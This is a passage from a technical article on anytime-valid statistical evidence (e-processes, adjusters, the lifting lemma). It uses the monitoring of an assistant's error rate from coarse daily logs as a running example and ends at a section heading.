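A customer decides whether to ask another question before anyone knows whether the answer will be right. Under the per-query limit, each term X − ε therefore averages at most zero whenever it occurs, and so does the sum. In the example with at most two questions, the sum is 0.98 if the first answer is wrong, 0.96 if only the second is, and −0.04 if both are right. These outcomes have probabilities of 2%, 1.96% and 96.04%, so the sum averages exactly zero. The bet is also valid for the session limit, and when every session has five queries it is the same as the earlier session bet with λ = 5μ.

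The factor must stay nonnegative even after the longest possible session without errors, so μ can be at most 1/(εL), where L is the number of labelled answers in that session. With a maximum of 50 labelled answers, μ can be at most 1. If sessions have no maximum length, the operator can decide in advance to label only the first 50 answers of each.

Overlapping sessions cause a further problem. Suppose 100 customers start at the same time and each leaves after a wrong answer. Once everyone has received one answer, the only closed sessions are those where that answer was wrong. If the sceptic multiplies each session's result into her wealth as the session closes, with μ = 1, her wealth then averages about 7 for an assistant with an error rate of exactly 2%. She can avoid this by entering sessions in the order they started, waiting for each one to close. The session limit then has to hold for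 sessions in that order.

Counting wrong answers may also be the wrong way to measure a session. Zhao's example of a task is to "resolve one billing dispute", which can take several turns. Anyone assessing such tasks has to define where each one begins and ends, and how to count customers who give up, reach a turn limit or go to a human. If the operator claims that at most 2% of disputes remain unresolved, each dispute is one observation, however many messages it took.

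### Counts whose general level changes

All these tests compare a count with a fixed limit, but the count sometimes rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose an operator gives a new version of the assistant half the traffic, chosen at random, and wants to know whether it is worse than the old one. Hard questions may raise both error rates on some days. But if the two versions are equally good at every moment, each error is equally likely to come from either. The sceptic, who needs only the two daily error counts, can bet that two thirds of the errors will come from the new version. Her wealth is then multiplied by 4/3 for each error that does and by 2/3 for each that doesn't. A day with 12 errors from the new version and 4 from the old multiplies it by 6.2.

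*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) gives sequential tests for such comparisons when the underlying rates vary over time. One application is a canary release, in which a company gives a new software version to some users first and counts its errors.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses a similar idea to monitor models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance, so early repayments rise even if the model still ranks borrowers well. Xu assumes that loan i repays early in month t with log-odds α_t + β_tθ_i, where θ_i is the model's own log-odds for that loan. The intercept α_t moves with the overall level of early repayment, and the slope β_t measures how strongly early repayment still follows the model's scores.

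Conditioning on the number of loans repaid early each month removes the intercept α_t. Suppose the model gives one loan four times the odds of another. If exactly one of them repays early, it is the higher-scored loan with probability 4/5 when the slope is 1 and 2/3 when the slope is 0.5, whatever the value of α_t. A sceptic who bets that the slope has fallen from 1 to 0.5 multiplies her wealth by 5/6 if the higher-scored loan repays early and by 5/3 if the other does. If the slope is still 1, the expected factor is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 5/3 = 1. Xu's test computes one such factor from all of a month's loans and multiplies the factors across months.

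Testing the slope requires the score and outcome of every loan, because the evidence about the slope is in which loans were repaid. A monthly total lacks this detail, but it is evidence about the level. In the running example, the slope test would check whether the day's errors still fell on the answers the assistant was least confident about. It would miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% if the odds of an error grew by the same factor for every answer.

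Xu applied the method to a sample of US mortgages from Freddie Mac, with 20,000 loans in each monthly check from 2016 to August 2025. A test of the level reached its threshold of 20 in January 2018, both for a model that was retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The slope test did not reach 20 for either model, although Xu had predicted before downloading the loan data that it would for the frozen one. A different rule, which compares slope estimates from different start dates, signaled a decline for the frozen model in April 2018. This rule guarantees only that false alarms take at least 20 months on average, but it gave an alarm in about 2% of simulated runs with the same loans and a constant slope.

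Ignoring the level makes the slope test slower to detect a change in slope. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55, a version of the test that restarts every month took a median of 45 months to detect the fall, compared with 16 months for a CUSUM on the scores. But the CUSUM also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had risen substantially, while the restarted slope test raised none.

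The method assumes that loans are independent given the month's level, so clusters matter here too. A shock that multiplies every borrower's odds by the same factor changes only the intercept. Shocks to particular groups of borrowers can affect the pattern, but in Xu's simulations of such shocks the false-alarm rate stayed between 3.6% and 6.4%, close to the 5% target.

### Private evidence in batches

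Some operators make their records coarse to protect privacy. A published e-value can leak information about the people behind the data, since a single wrong answer doubles the sceptic's wealth. *Differential privacy* limits this leak by adding random noise, so that changing one record only slightly changes the probability of any published result.

If the operator adds noise with an average of zero to the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth, the resulting wealth is too large on average to be a valid e-value, because exponentiating magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 would raise an average wealth of 1 to 1.65. *Differentially Private E-Values* therefore subtracts a correction from the logarithm, equal to half the variance for normal noise. The published figure is then a valid e-value, but each release weakens the evidence.

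For the bet on 4%, changing one label changes the log wealth by at most 0.71. At the weakest privacy setting in the paper's monitoring experiment, each release then lowers log wealth by 0.25 on average. The sceptic gains 3.17 a day at a true rate of 4%, so a daily release leaves her with 2.92. If the operator published after every 20 answers, the releases would reduce her log wealth by 5.1 a day, which is more than she gains, so her wealth would shrink. At the strictest setting, one release lowers log wealth by about 640, or 200 days of gains.

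These figures are for protecting one labelled answer. Protecting a customer who contributed five answers requires 25 times the variance, which also makes the penalty 25 times as large. At the weakest setting, the penalty is 6.4 per release, so the operator would have to publish about once a week instead of daily.

The paper's experiment monitored a classifier in batches and multiplied the private e-values from each batch. After a simulated change, the private test often raised its alarm at nearly the same time as the ordinary test, even at strict privacy settings. That result depends on each batch having enough data to outweigh the noise added for privacy.

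Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, study how to choose the batches. Larger batches spread the noise over more data but delay the next figure. The researchers judge a method by its expected log wealth when someone stops, because long-run growth alone ignores the delay and would favour impractically large batches. Their algorithm publishes a new figure at planned times, with batches that eventually grow longer, and repeats the last figure in between, which causes no further privacy loss. After a minimum waiting time, its expected log wealth stays within a chosen constant factor of the best that any private method can achieve.

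They tested it on the claim that an event happens 30% of the time, against several other rates and at several privacy levels. Across 100 runs per setting, it consistently stopped earlier than DP-SPRT, a private version of a classical sequential test. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from a single experiment.

Under their definition of a private e-process, the privacy guarantee applies to the original data and the e-process guarantee applies to the sequence of published figures. The e-process guarantee therefore does not cover an engineer who also reads the query log.

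## When evidence from coarse logs may be read

An engineer who reads the query log can still trust an alarm from an e-process based on the daily totals. Reporting the e-process's current value requires more care, because the engineer can use information that is not yet in the daily totals to choose when to report it.

### A report that dodges every loss

Suppose a daily e-process starts at 1 and either doubles or falls to zero every midnight, with equal probability if the null hypothesis is true. Each midday, an operator can see from the query log which will happen that night. If the e-process will double, the operator continues. If it will fall to zero, the operator stops and reports the value on the dashboard, which was last updated at midnight.

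The first bad news comes on day k with probability 1/2ᵏ, when the dashboard shows 2ᵏ⁻¹. Each day therefore adds ½ to the expected report. With probability 1/2ᴷ there is no bad news in K days, and the operator reports 2ᴷ, which adds 1. The total is

K × ½ + 1 = 1 + K/2.

Over 30 days the report averages 16. A handful of reports would not show this, because half of them are exactly 1 and the average comes from rare large values.

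The 5% limit on false alarms still holds. To reach 20, the process has to double five times in a row, which has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%, whether or not anyone looks at midday.

The inflated average does harm when someone reuses the report. Suppose the operator ends a monitoring period this way every month, and the next month's sceptic takes the reported value as her starting stake. No report is below 1, so the running product can't fall. If the null hypothesis is true throughout, the probability that the product has reached 20 is 11% after two months, 36% after four and 96% after twelve. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, warn against multiplying or averaging values stopped in this way, and against using them in procedures that test many hypotheses at once.

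The assistant's sceptic never loses everything in a day, so the effect on her figures is smaller. Under the earlier noon rule, the reported evidence averages 1.60 after one day. The best possible noon rule raises the average to 3.9 over a week and 8.2 over thirty days. The average can never exceed 62, because a morning of 200 correct answers still leaves the sceptic with 1/62 of her stake.

### Why the alarm survives

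Wang and Ramdas give a short proof. Let T be the time at which someone reads the e-process M, chosen in any way. If M is at least 20 at time T, then M has reached 20 at some time, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that is at most 5% if the model is within its limit. Pérez-Ortiz, Lardy and colleagues (2022), in *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime-Valid Testing*, point out that T may even depend on future observations. For example, if the model was within its limit all year, a manager who picks the highest of the year's midnight figures in December has at most a 5% chance of finding one above 20.

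Choe and Ramdas extend this to any bound on the probability of an event that the coarse record alone determines. P-processes and confidence sequences, such as a lower bound on the error rate computed from daily totals, are therefore safe to read at any moment. If the doubling process is at 4 when the bad news arrives, the operator can report a p-value of 1/4 at midday. The result does not cover an alarm that combines the midnight figure with the morning's errors, because the daily record alone does not determine when such an alarm goes off.

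### Coin flips and measurements

In Choe and Ramdas's experiment with random zeros and ones, in effect coin flips, the conformal test martingale averaged 1.39 at the first run of five zeros. The average exceeds 1 because someone who sees the flips can tell that some of the bets have favorable odds.

The martingale multiplies its value by ½ + p at each step, where p is the conformal p-value of the new flip. To someone who sees only the p-values, p is uniform between 0 and 1, so the bet is fair. But the p-value of a one falls between 0 and the share of ones so far, and the p-value of a zero falls between that share and 1. The next bet therefore gains on average when the share is above 30%, the true chance of a one, and loses on average when it is below. If five of the first ten flips were ones, the next bet gains 9% on average. If only one of the ten was a one, it loses 9% on average. A run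 of five zeros lowers the share of ones, so stopping there avoids bets that would tend to lose.

The e-process that averaged only 0.25 in the same experiment uses *universal inference*. It divides the probability of the observed flips under a mixture of alternatives by the highest probability that any single coin gives them. In these alternatives, the chance of a one depends on the previous flip. The true coin cannot give the flips more than that highest probability, so the ratio is never more than the wealth of a sceptic who bets on the mixture against the true coin. Her bets are fair to someone who sees every flip.

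A simulation with only one stopping rule can miss the problem. Choe and Ramdas also tried a well-known variant that splits the bettor's money between betting on high p-values, betting on low ones and not betting. The variant's average stayed at or below 1 in their simulations, but no theorem guarantees this for stopping times based on the flips.

In the example from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that measurements come from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown spread. The test records each measurement divided by the absolute value of the first, so only the sign of the first measurement remains. The e-value is always 1 after one measurement. After two, it is large if the difference between them is small relative to their size.

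Suppose an observer who sees the raw measurements stops after the first if its size is below about 0.44 or above about 1.70, and otherwise takes a second. If the true standard deviation is 1, the e-value at the stopping time averages about 1.19. When the first measurement has a size of about 1, the second is most likely to be proportionally close to it, and the e-value after both averages about 1.5. Outside the observer's range, a second measurement would give an average below 1, but the observer doesn't take one. An e-value must average at most 1 for every standard deviation the null hypothesis allows, so exceeding 1 on average when the standard deviation is 1 is enough to break the guarantee.

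Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues consider such stopping rules unlikely in practice. *E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) takes the same view of a similar e-process, whose record keeps only each measurement's difference from the first. It says stopping is still permitted "to all practical intents and purposes". Choe and Ramdas are more cautious and argue that evidence built from a coarse record is not truly immune to peeking.

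The first view seems reasonable for the test of a mean, since hardly anyone would end a study because its first measurement was unusually small. It seems less reasonable for daily totals, because at midday they don't yet include the morning's answers, which are a common reason to stop.

### Late logs and lossy logs

A coarse log can contain everything but arrive late, or it can leave something out for good.

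A nightly export of the full query log delays information without losing any. If the operator decides at noon to stop, the midnight export will contain everything they saw, so the coming midnight is a stopping time of the export's own filtration and the midnight figure is valid. In the doubling example, an operator who waits until midnight has to report zero after bad news, and the average report returns to exactly 1. With a delayed but complete log, the reported figure must be at least as recent as the newest information behind the decision.

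The same repair works for other periods. Choe and Ramdas describe a test of independence that bets on observations two at a time, so someone who decides to stop after the seventh observation must wait for the eighth. With a session log, an operator who decides to stop must wait for every conversation open at that time to close.

The wait is longer for forecasts made several days ahead because several outcomes are still pending. One method, which Choe and Ramdas credit to Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, runs h e-processes side by side for forecasts made h days ahead. The plain average of these e-processes is valid h − 1 days after the decision to stop, which is two days for three-day forecasts. The operator has to ignore whatever arrives in those two days, because changing the decision would start a new wait.

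Waiting for the midnight figure may not help when the log omits information the operator has. Suppose that, given the earlier totals, the daily figure is equally likely to double or fall to zero. The totals do not include the topics of each evening's questions, but the operator can use those topics to tell what the figure will do the next day. They can then stop just before the first loss they foresee, and so avoid every loss except one on the first day. The expected report over K days is (K + 1)/2, or 15.5 over 30 days, even though every report uses the latest midnight figure.

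Waiting one more day would solve the problem in that example, but not if the topics predicted the whole next week. In the coin-flip experiment, no wait is long enough, because the p-values never fully reveal the flips that triggered the stop.

### When the bets stay fair

A coarse e-process can be valid for someone who has read everything. Let L_d be the factor by which day d multiplies the sceptic's wealth, and let 𝓕_{d−1} now stand for everything in the query log up to the midnight before. If

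E[L_d | 𝓕_{d−1}] ≤ 1 for every day d,

her midnight figures form an e-process for a reader of the full log too. That reader can stop at any midnight, for any reason found in the log.

The formula for a day's product of bets meets this condition under the per-query limit, which caps each answer's chance of being wrong given everything before it, including the order and topics of earlier questions. The daily totals omit order and topics, but under the null hypothesis this information could not have helped anyone predict an error chance above the limit. The condition can fail if the operator claims only that a day has at most 8 errors on average, given the earlier totals, because evening topics might then predict a day with few or many errors even if the claim is true.

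| Evidence | At a moment chosen from the raw data | At the next midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Full query log, exported at midnight | may be inflated | valid |
| Daily totals, per-query limit | may be inflated | valid |
| Daily totals, limit on the average day given earlier totals | may be inflated | may still be inflated |
| Conformal test martingale | may be inflated | may still be inflated |

An operator with the query log can get a figure at noon by applying the formula to the counts so far. After 4 errors in 200 answers, the sceptic who began the day with 1 has 0.28. That figure is valid at noon under the per-query limit, but the dashboard still shows 1.

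An e-process stays valid when extra information is used to decide when to stop, provided that information is independent of the data. Choe and Ramdas note that their universal-inference e-process stays valid for someone who also sees the random numbers that the conformal method uses to break ties. Stopping because of such a number is like stopping at a time fixed in advance, such as the first day of a holiday the engineer booked months ago. Stopping because of customer complaints may not be valid, since complaints depend on the model's errors.

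Coarsening can also strengthen evidence while leaving fewer times when anyone can read it. In *Rao-Blackwellized e-variables*, de Roos, Chugg and colleagues (2026) prove that replacing an e-value with its average given a *sufficient statistic* never lowers its expected logarithm, provided that expectation is well defined. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown parameter.

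Suppose a sceptic bets on only the first of the day's 400 answers, with the factor 1 + λ(X₁ − ε). If answers are independent and the error rate is constant, the day's error count k is a sufficient statistic. Averaging the factor given k yields 1 + λ(k/400 − ε), which uses all 400 answers but can't be computed before midnight. For e-processes, de Roos and colleagues prove validity only at stopping times that depend on the coarser record alone. In one of their examples, the record is coarser because a researcher pledges not to look at the data during an initial period.

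### How the query log gets into the decision

To check a reported figure, the operator can ask whether someone who saw only the coarse log could have chosen to report at the same moment. A report on the first of every month passes this check, and so does a report at the first midnight when the figure reaches 20. An operator who reports on a fixed schedule can read the query log at any time, as long as nothing in it changes the schedule.

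Dashboards can easily make the check fail. Many would show a live count of errors beside last night's evidence, so anyone who copies the evidence at 3 p.m. has also seen the day's errors so far. The problem can be detected from timestamps, because a report written between two midnights cannot have followed a rule based only on midnight figures.

Incident reports can understate or overstate the evidence, depending on what prompted them. Suppose an analyst reports last night's figure of 1 whenever the morning has six or more errors, and otherwise waits for midnight. At an error rate of exactly 2%, the reports average 0.40, so they understate the evidence. Reports written when an incident closes risk overstating it. For example, an engineer might install a fix, see a clean morning, and write up the case with last night's figure before the new labels can lower it. Leaving the monitor running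 because no complaint has arrived is also a decision based on the query log.

Manual log review can reveal content that the totals don't include. A reviewer might read fifty conversations, conclude that the errors all came from one discontinued product, and end the monitoring period that evening. Waiting until midnight keeps the evidence valid if the sceptic's bets are fair given the full log. If they are not, the operator can report the p-process instead, or apply an adjuster, which restores validity but weakens the evidence.

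The operator can look for signs of this by recording the time and reason for every report, then later comparing each reported figure with the next one. In the doubling example, every midday report is followed by a zero that night. If the evidence regularly drops more after a report than after an ordinary midnight, the people writing the reports probably knew it was about to drop.

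## Making evidence from coarse logs valid at any moment

At 3 p.m., an operator can report last night's p-value from the daily totals unchanged. An e-value from the same totals must first be reduced, for example from 20 to 1.78 under the default method of Choe and Ramdas, because its guarantee limits an average rather than the probability of an event, as a p-value's does.

### Why probabilities carry over

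The *lifting lemma* concerns events ξ_t, one for each time t, that a coarse record determines. An example is "the daily e-process is at least 20 at time t". If P(ξ_τ) ≤ α at every stopping time τ of the daily totals, the same bound holds at every stopping time of the query log.

To prove it, take the rule "stop the first time the event occurs". Someone with only the daily totals can follow this rule, so the bound applies to it, and therefore

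P(ξ_t occurs at some time t) ≤ α.

The second half of the proof uses the same argument that justifies the alarm at 20. If the event holds at a time T, however T is chosen, then it has occurred at some time, and the probability that it ever occurs is at most α.

The first half fails if the coarse record does not determine the event. Suppose each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and let ξ_t be the event that answer t is wrong. Someone who sees no labels can only stop at a query number fixed in advance, where the event has a 2% chance of occurring, but someone who reads the query log can stop at the first wrong answer, where the event is certain.

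The event is "p_t is at most α" for a p-process, "the alarm is on at time t" for a threshold test, and "the bound is above the true rate at time t" for a lower confidence bound on a constant error rate. All three therefore keep their guarantees, without adjustment, for someone who reads the query log.

Procedures that rely on the size of an e-value do not get this automatically. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) studies e-BH, a method that uses e-values to pick out false claims from a long list. Suppose an operator runs 20 assistants, each with its own log, and uses e-BH to name the ones that have broken their limits. E-BH controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of wrongly named assistants among those named. If the operator reads all 20 logs to decide when to stop, the evidence from each log may be valid only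 as the inverse of a p-value. The false discovery rate could then reach 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, times its limit, which is 18% for a limit of 5%.

### The average run length of a coarse detector

A detector that runs on daily totals raises its alarm on the same day whether or not anyone is also reading the query log, so its average time to a false alarm does not change. A Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 365 still averages at least 365 days to a false alarm, and the probability of one in the first 30 days is still at most 8.2%. Shin and colleagues' proof of the bound on the average uses the detector's guarantee at only one stopping time, the alarm itself, which is determined by the daily totals.

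Ramdas also proves a stronger guarantee, which does depend on the record. If monitoring ends at a stopping time σ, the probability of a false alarm from an e-detector with threshold b is at most E[σ]/b. Suppose a detector with b = 365 has a 1/365 chance of a false alarm each midnight, independently. Suppose also that after the first midnight, an analyst can tell from the query log whether an alarm will come at the second, and continues monitoring for another day only if it will. Monitoring then lasts 1.003 days on average, so the guarantee would limit the false-alarm probability to 0.27%, but the actual probability is 0.55%.

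Reporting the detector's current value is no safer than reporting an e-process's, because both guarantees limit an average. An operator who can end monitoring early should therefore report the average run length or the probability of a false alarm by a fixed date.

### Peeking and the running maximum

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a bettor starts with 1, and each flip of a fair coin multiplies her wealth by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. After the first flip, an analyst can see the result of the second in another data stream. The analyst waits for the second flip if it will be heads and otherwise stops after the first.

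| Flips | Wealth after one flip | Wealth after two | Analyst reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Heads, tails | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Tails, heads | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tails, tails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the report averages 1.25. The probability bounds still hold. A report of at least 2.25 has a probability of 25%, which is below the 44% limit from Ville's inequality.

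In every row the analyst reports the larger of the two figures, and the operator in the doubling example who stops just before each loss also always reports the highest value so far. Nobody can report more than that, however much they know, so the average report is at most the average running maximum. This is also why a limit on an average doesn't carry over to the chosen moment as a limit on a probability does. If an event holds at the chosen moment, it occurs at some time, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that. For an average, the matching quantity is the expected maximum, and Ville's inequality gives no useful limit on it.

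Let N be the daily e-process and N* its running maximum, counting the starting value of 1. Ville's inequality gives P(N* ≥ x) ≤ 1/x. The average of a nonnegative quantity is the area under its curve of such probabilities, so the only bound that follows is

E[N*] ≤ 1 + ∫₁^∞ (1/x) dx,

and the integral is infinite.

The expected maximum often grows without limit. Choe and Ramdas show this for bettors who keep betting and whose wealth can grow by only a limited factor per step. If that factor is at most 2, as for the sceptic's bet on a 4% error rate, and the assistant errs at exactly 2%, her wealth reaches any level x with probability at least 1/(2x). Her chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore between 2.5% and 5%. The area under 1/(2x) is also infinite, so her expected maximum grows without limit the longer she bets, even though the claim is true.

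### Adjusters

An *adjuster* is an increasing function A, defined for e ≥ 1 and never negative, with

∫₁^∞ A(e)/e² de ≤ 1.

Applied to the running maximum, it gives a figure that averages at most 1 at any moment.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) explains the condition as a budget. It considers a regulator that gives a drug company more of the market as evidence from a trial accumulates. The regulator can't take a reward back, and it wants a company with an ineffective drug to gain no more on average than the cost of entering. It can promise a payment r the first time the evidence reaches a milestone a. If the drug is ineffective, the evidence reaches a with probability at most 1/a, by Ville's inequality, so the promise costs at most r/a on average. With an entry cost of 1, the regulator can make any set of promises whose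 r/a values add up to at most 1.

For example, it could pay 10 at a milestone of 20 and another 50 at a milestone of 100, since 10/20 + 50/100 = 1. The total paid is then an adjuster, equal to 0 below 20, 10 from 20 up to 100, and 60 from 100 on. Every adjuster comes from such a schedule, possibly with infinitely many tiny payments, and the integral is the sum of each payment divided by its milestone.

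The regulator could also use the whole budget at a single milestone, the alarm threshold of 20. That adjuster returns 0 until the maximum reaches 20, and 20 from then on. It loses nothing at the threshold, but it returns 0 for a maximum of 19 and only 20 for a maximum of 10,000. Other adjusters return less at 20 because they keep part of the budget for other levels.

An adjuster's output never exceeds its input. Because A is increasing, the part of the integral beyond any level y is at least A(y)/y. That part is also at most 1, so A(y) ≤ y. As y grows, the part beyond it shrinks to zero, and so does A(y)/y. An adjuster therefore can't always keep a fixed share of the evidence, such as a tenth, without pushing the integral above 1.

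### Lifting an e-process in three steps

Choe and Ramdas prove that if N is an e-process for the daily totals, then A(N*) is an e-process for the query log.

**From e-process to p-process.** By Ville's inequality, p_t = 1/N*_t is a p-process for someone who sees only the daily totals.

**The free lift.** By the lifting lemma, p_t is also a p-process for someone who reads the query log.

**The conversion back.** Define C(p) = A(1/p), which falls as p rises. Substituting p = 1/e gives

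∫₀¹ C(p) dp = ∫₁^∞ A(e)/e² de ≤ 1.

Let τ be any stopping time of the query log. If the null hypothesis is true, p_τ is at most u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. It therefore tends to be at least as large as a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Since C is decreasing, C(p_τ) averages no more than C would for the uniform number, which is the integral on the left. So

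E[A(N*_τ)] = E[C(p_τ)] ≤ 1.

### What the adjustment costs

One family of adjusters is A(e) = κe^(1−κ), with κ between 0 and 1. Large values of κ keep more of weak evidence and small values keep more of strong evidence. To avoid having to choose, Choe and Ramdas average over all values of κ, which gives the *mixture adjuster*

A(e) = (e − 1 − ln e)/(ln e)², with A(1) = ½.

Two alternatives are the *square-root adjuster*, √e − 1, and a "zero" adjuster, which returns 0 when e is below about 7.39 and 2e/(ln e)² otherwise. de Heide (2026), in *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence*, describes a further adjustment that can be applied to the mixture, replacing its lifted figure L with 2L − 1. L is never below ½, so 2L − 1 is never negative. L also averages at most 1, so 2L − 1 averages at most 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

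| Largest value so far | Mixture | 2 × mixture − 1 | Square root | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 3.47 | 4.46 |
| 100 | 4.45 | 7.90 | 9.00 | 9.43 |
| 1,000 | 20.8 | 40.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 |
| 10,000 | 118 | 235 | 99 | 236 |
| Value needed to reach 20 | 947 | 376 | 441 | 340 |

The columns differ because each adjuster divides the budget differently. The mixture uses half of it on the ½ that it returns whatever the evidence. De Heide's version uses that half for stronger evidence instead. The zero adjuster uses none of the budget on values below 7.39 and half of it at 7.39 itself. The square-root adjuster uses 90% of the budget on values up to 100, so it falls behind at high values.

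Choe and Ramdas use the mixture adjuster by default because it eventually gives a larger value than the square-root adjuster, but only once the maximum passes about 5,300. For maxima between about 3 and that point, the square-root adjuster gives the larger value, and many reports from a monitored assistant would fall in that range. An operator who wants a readable figure for moderate evidence is therefore better off with the square root. The mixture suits long runs of strong evidence, or cases where the figure should never be zero.

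The zero adjuster gives a larger value than the square-root adjuster wherever it doesn't return 0. It suits a figure that only has to trigger an alarm, and Choe and Ramdas use it to compare detection rates. It is a poor choice for reporting the strength of evidence, because the incident file would show 0 for evidence of 7 and 3.7 for evidence of 8. The operator has to choose an adjuster before seeing the data, because picking whichever one gives the largest value afterwards would lose the validity guarantee.

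In the doubling example, applying the mixture adjuster before reporting lowers the midday operator's average report over thirty days from 16 to 0.82. The average stays below 0.86 however long the monitoring lasts. In Choe and Ramdas's coin-flip experiment, the same adjuster lowered the conformal test martingale's average from 1.39 to 0.60.

For an assistant with 16 errors every day, the daily figure is 24 after one day, 570 after two and 13,600 after three. The mixture adjuster turns these into 2.0, 14 and 150, so the lifted figure passes 20 after the third day instead of the first. With any of the other three adjusters, it passes 20 after the second day. An alarm based on the daily figure alone needs no adjuster, so it still comes after the first day.

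Choe and Ramdas measured how much power is lost by adjusting on sequences of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one switched every 100 steps between 30% and a higher value. They averaged a conformal test martingale with their universal-inference e-process and tested at the 10% level over 2,000 steps. When the higher value was 50%, adjusting the martingale with the zero adjuster cut the detection rate from 84% to 65%. When it was 60% or 70%, both versions detected the change in every run. The 84% is only a benchmark, because the unadjusted average has no guarantee at stopping times that depend on the raw data.

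Although lifting reduces the evidence, the lifted figure never falls. If the daily e-process peaks at 1,000 and drops to 3, the mixture stays at 20.8. Adjusters were originally meant to protect a bettor against such losses. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses them this way in a change detector, so that evidence from one stretch of data survives a later decline. The drawback for an incident report is that the figure stays at 20.8 even after engineers have fixed the assistant, so the report has to make clear that the figure describes the strongest evidence so far, not the assistant's present state.

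### When an adjuster is necessary

Choe and Ramdas also prove a converse. If an increasing function turns the running maximum of every e-process, for every null hypothesis, into an e-process for any finer record, then the function satisfies the integral condition and is therefore an adjuster.

A sceptic who makes very small bets shows why. Her wealth hardly overshoots any level, so if her bets are fair and she never stops, the probability that she ever reaches x is almost exactly 1/x. The long-run average of A(N*) is therefore almost exactly ∫₁^∞ A(e)/e² de. If this integral were larger than 1, A(N*) would average more than 1 in the long run, even if nobody could look at a finer record.

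The result covers only increasing functions of the running maximum that have to work in every case. It leaves several other possibilities open:

- A function can be fitted to one particular bet. The assistant's daily figure often jumps well past a level, so its chance of ever reaching x is below 1/x and a more generous function could be valid. The same function might fail if the operator changed the bet.
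- A method can use more of the history than its maximum. Any e-process that never falls is valid at every moment, because its value is never more than its final limit, which averages at most 1. Chugg and colleagues construct one that no adjusted running maximum can match.
- The bets may be fair to a reader of the full log, in which case the figure needs no adjuster at the times when it is up to date. Wang and colleagues prove this for several data streams when each round's outcomes depend on the past only through information recorded at the start of the round. The streams may still affect one another within a round.

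De Heide's main example is a medical trial in which several treatments share a control group and new treatments join during the trial. The committee that decides when to stop sees the results for every treatment, so an e-process valid only for one treatment's record may not be valid when the committee stops. Lifting solves this problem however the treatments' results depend on each other. In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes, de Heide instead checks directly that the bets are fair given the whole trial's history, which avoids the loss of evidence from lifting.

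Functions of both the maximum and the current value seem a natural way to lose less. One example is

½√N* + ½N/√N*,

which equals √N whenever N is at its peak. It is valid for someone who sees only the coarse record. But it rises and falls with N, so a person who can foresee a fall can still report just before it. In the coin-flip experiment its average was 1.09. In the doubling example, the operator who peeks would report an average of 1.71 over thirty days. Giving more weight to the current value makes the function less protective, and at the extreme it simply returns N.

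### Coarseness and long-run power

The amount of evidence lost in lifting depends only on the running maximum. A maximum of 100 becomes 4.45 under the mixture whether it came from hourly or monthly totals, because the proof assumes only that the finer record contains the coarse one. The lifted figure is therefore valid even for someone who has read the query log, the customer complaints and the engineers' messages. A second adjustment would needlessly weaken the evidence. The first turns a maximum of 1,000 into 20.8, and the second would reduce that to 1.82.

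An operator who lacks only the last ten minutes of labels loses as much evidence to the adjustment as one who lacks a month of them, and would do better to wait ten minutes. Coarseness does affect how quickly the e-process grows before the adjustment, and a record with no information about errors provides no evidence to adjust.

If the coarse e-process grows without limit when the claim is false, the lifted one does too, under any of the four adjusters in the table. The square root always halves the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth, but the mixture takes away a smaller share of it as evidence accumulates. If an assistant makes 16 errors a day, the logarithm grows by 3.17 each day. After ten days it is 31.7, and the mixture subtracts about 6.9. After a hundred days it is 317, and the mixture subtracts 11.5.

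Lifting helps with claims such as exchangeability, for which no test martingale can grow in the full record of the data. Useful martingales exist in coarser records, and lifting one gives an e-process that is valid in the full record and eventually detects anything the original would have. The lifted process is no longer a martingale, so the limit on test martingales does not apply to it.

### Random thresholds

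An operator can recover some of the lost power by using a random number. Suppose monitoring ends at a moment chosen from the query log, and the daily e-process has never reached 20. The operator draws U uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of all the data, and raises an alarm if A(N*) ≥ 20U. Choe and Ramdas show that the total probability of a false alarm, including any raised earlier at the usual threshold of 20, is still at most 5%.

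If the daily e-process peaked at 15, the mixture gives 1.54 and the final draw raises an alarm with probability 7.7%. The zero adjuster gives 4.09 and a probability of 20%. The operator may draw only once, and the decision to stop must not depend on the result. Drawing again every afternoon would soon raise an alarm whether or not the model had failed.

The operator has to adjust the value before comparing it with 20U. The free lift for p-values doesn't cover comparing the unadjusted value with 20U, because the lifting lemma doesn't apply to an event that depends on U, which the daily totals don't contain. In the doubling example, an operator who stopped just before the first loss and then drew U would raise a false alarm 15.6% of the time. Choe and Ramdas measured a false alarm rate of 6.6% in the coin-flip experiment. They also prove that the rate can never exceed 20% when the nominal rate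 is 5%. To guarantee 5% without adjusting first, the operator would have to replace 20U with about 115U, which could easily cancel the benefit of randomizing.

Even with the right order, two operators with identical logs could reach different decisions, which would be hard to defend if the alarm took the assistant offline.

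## Combining the logs into one alarm or one reported figure

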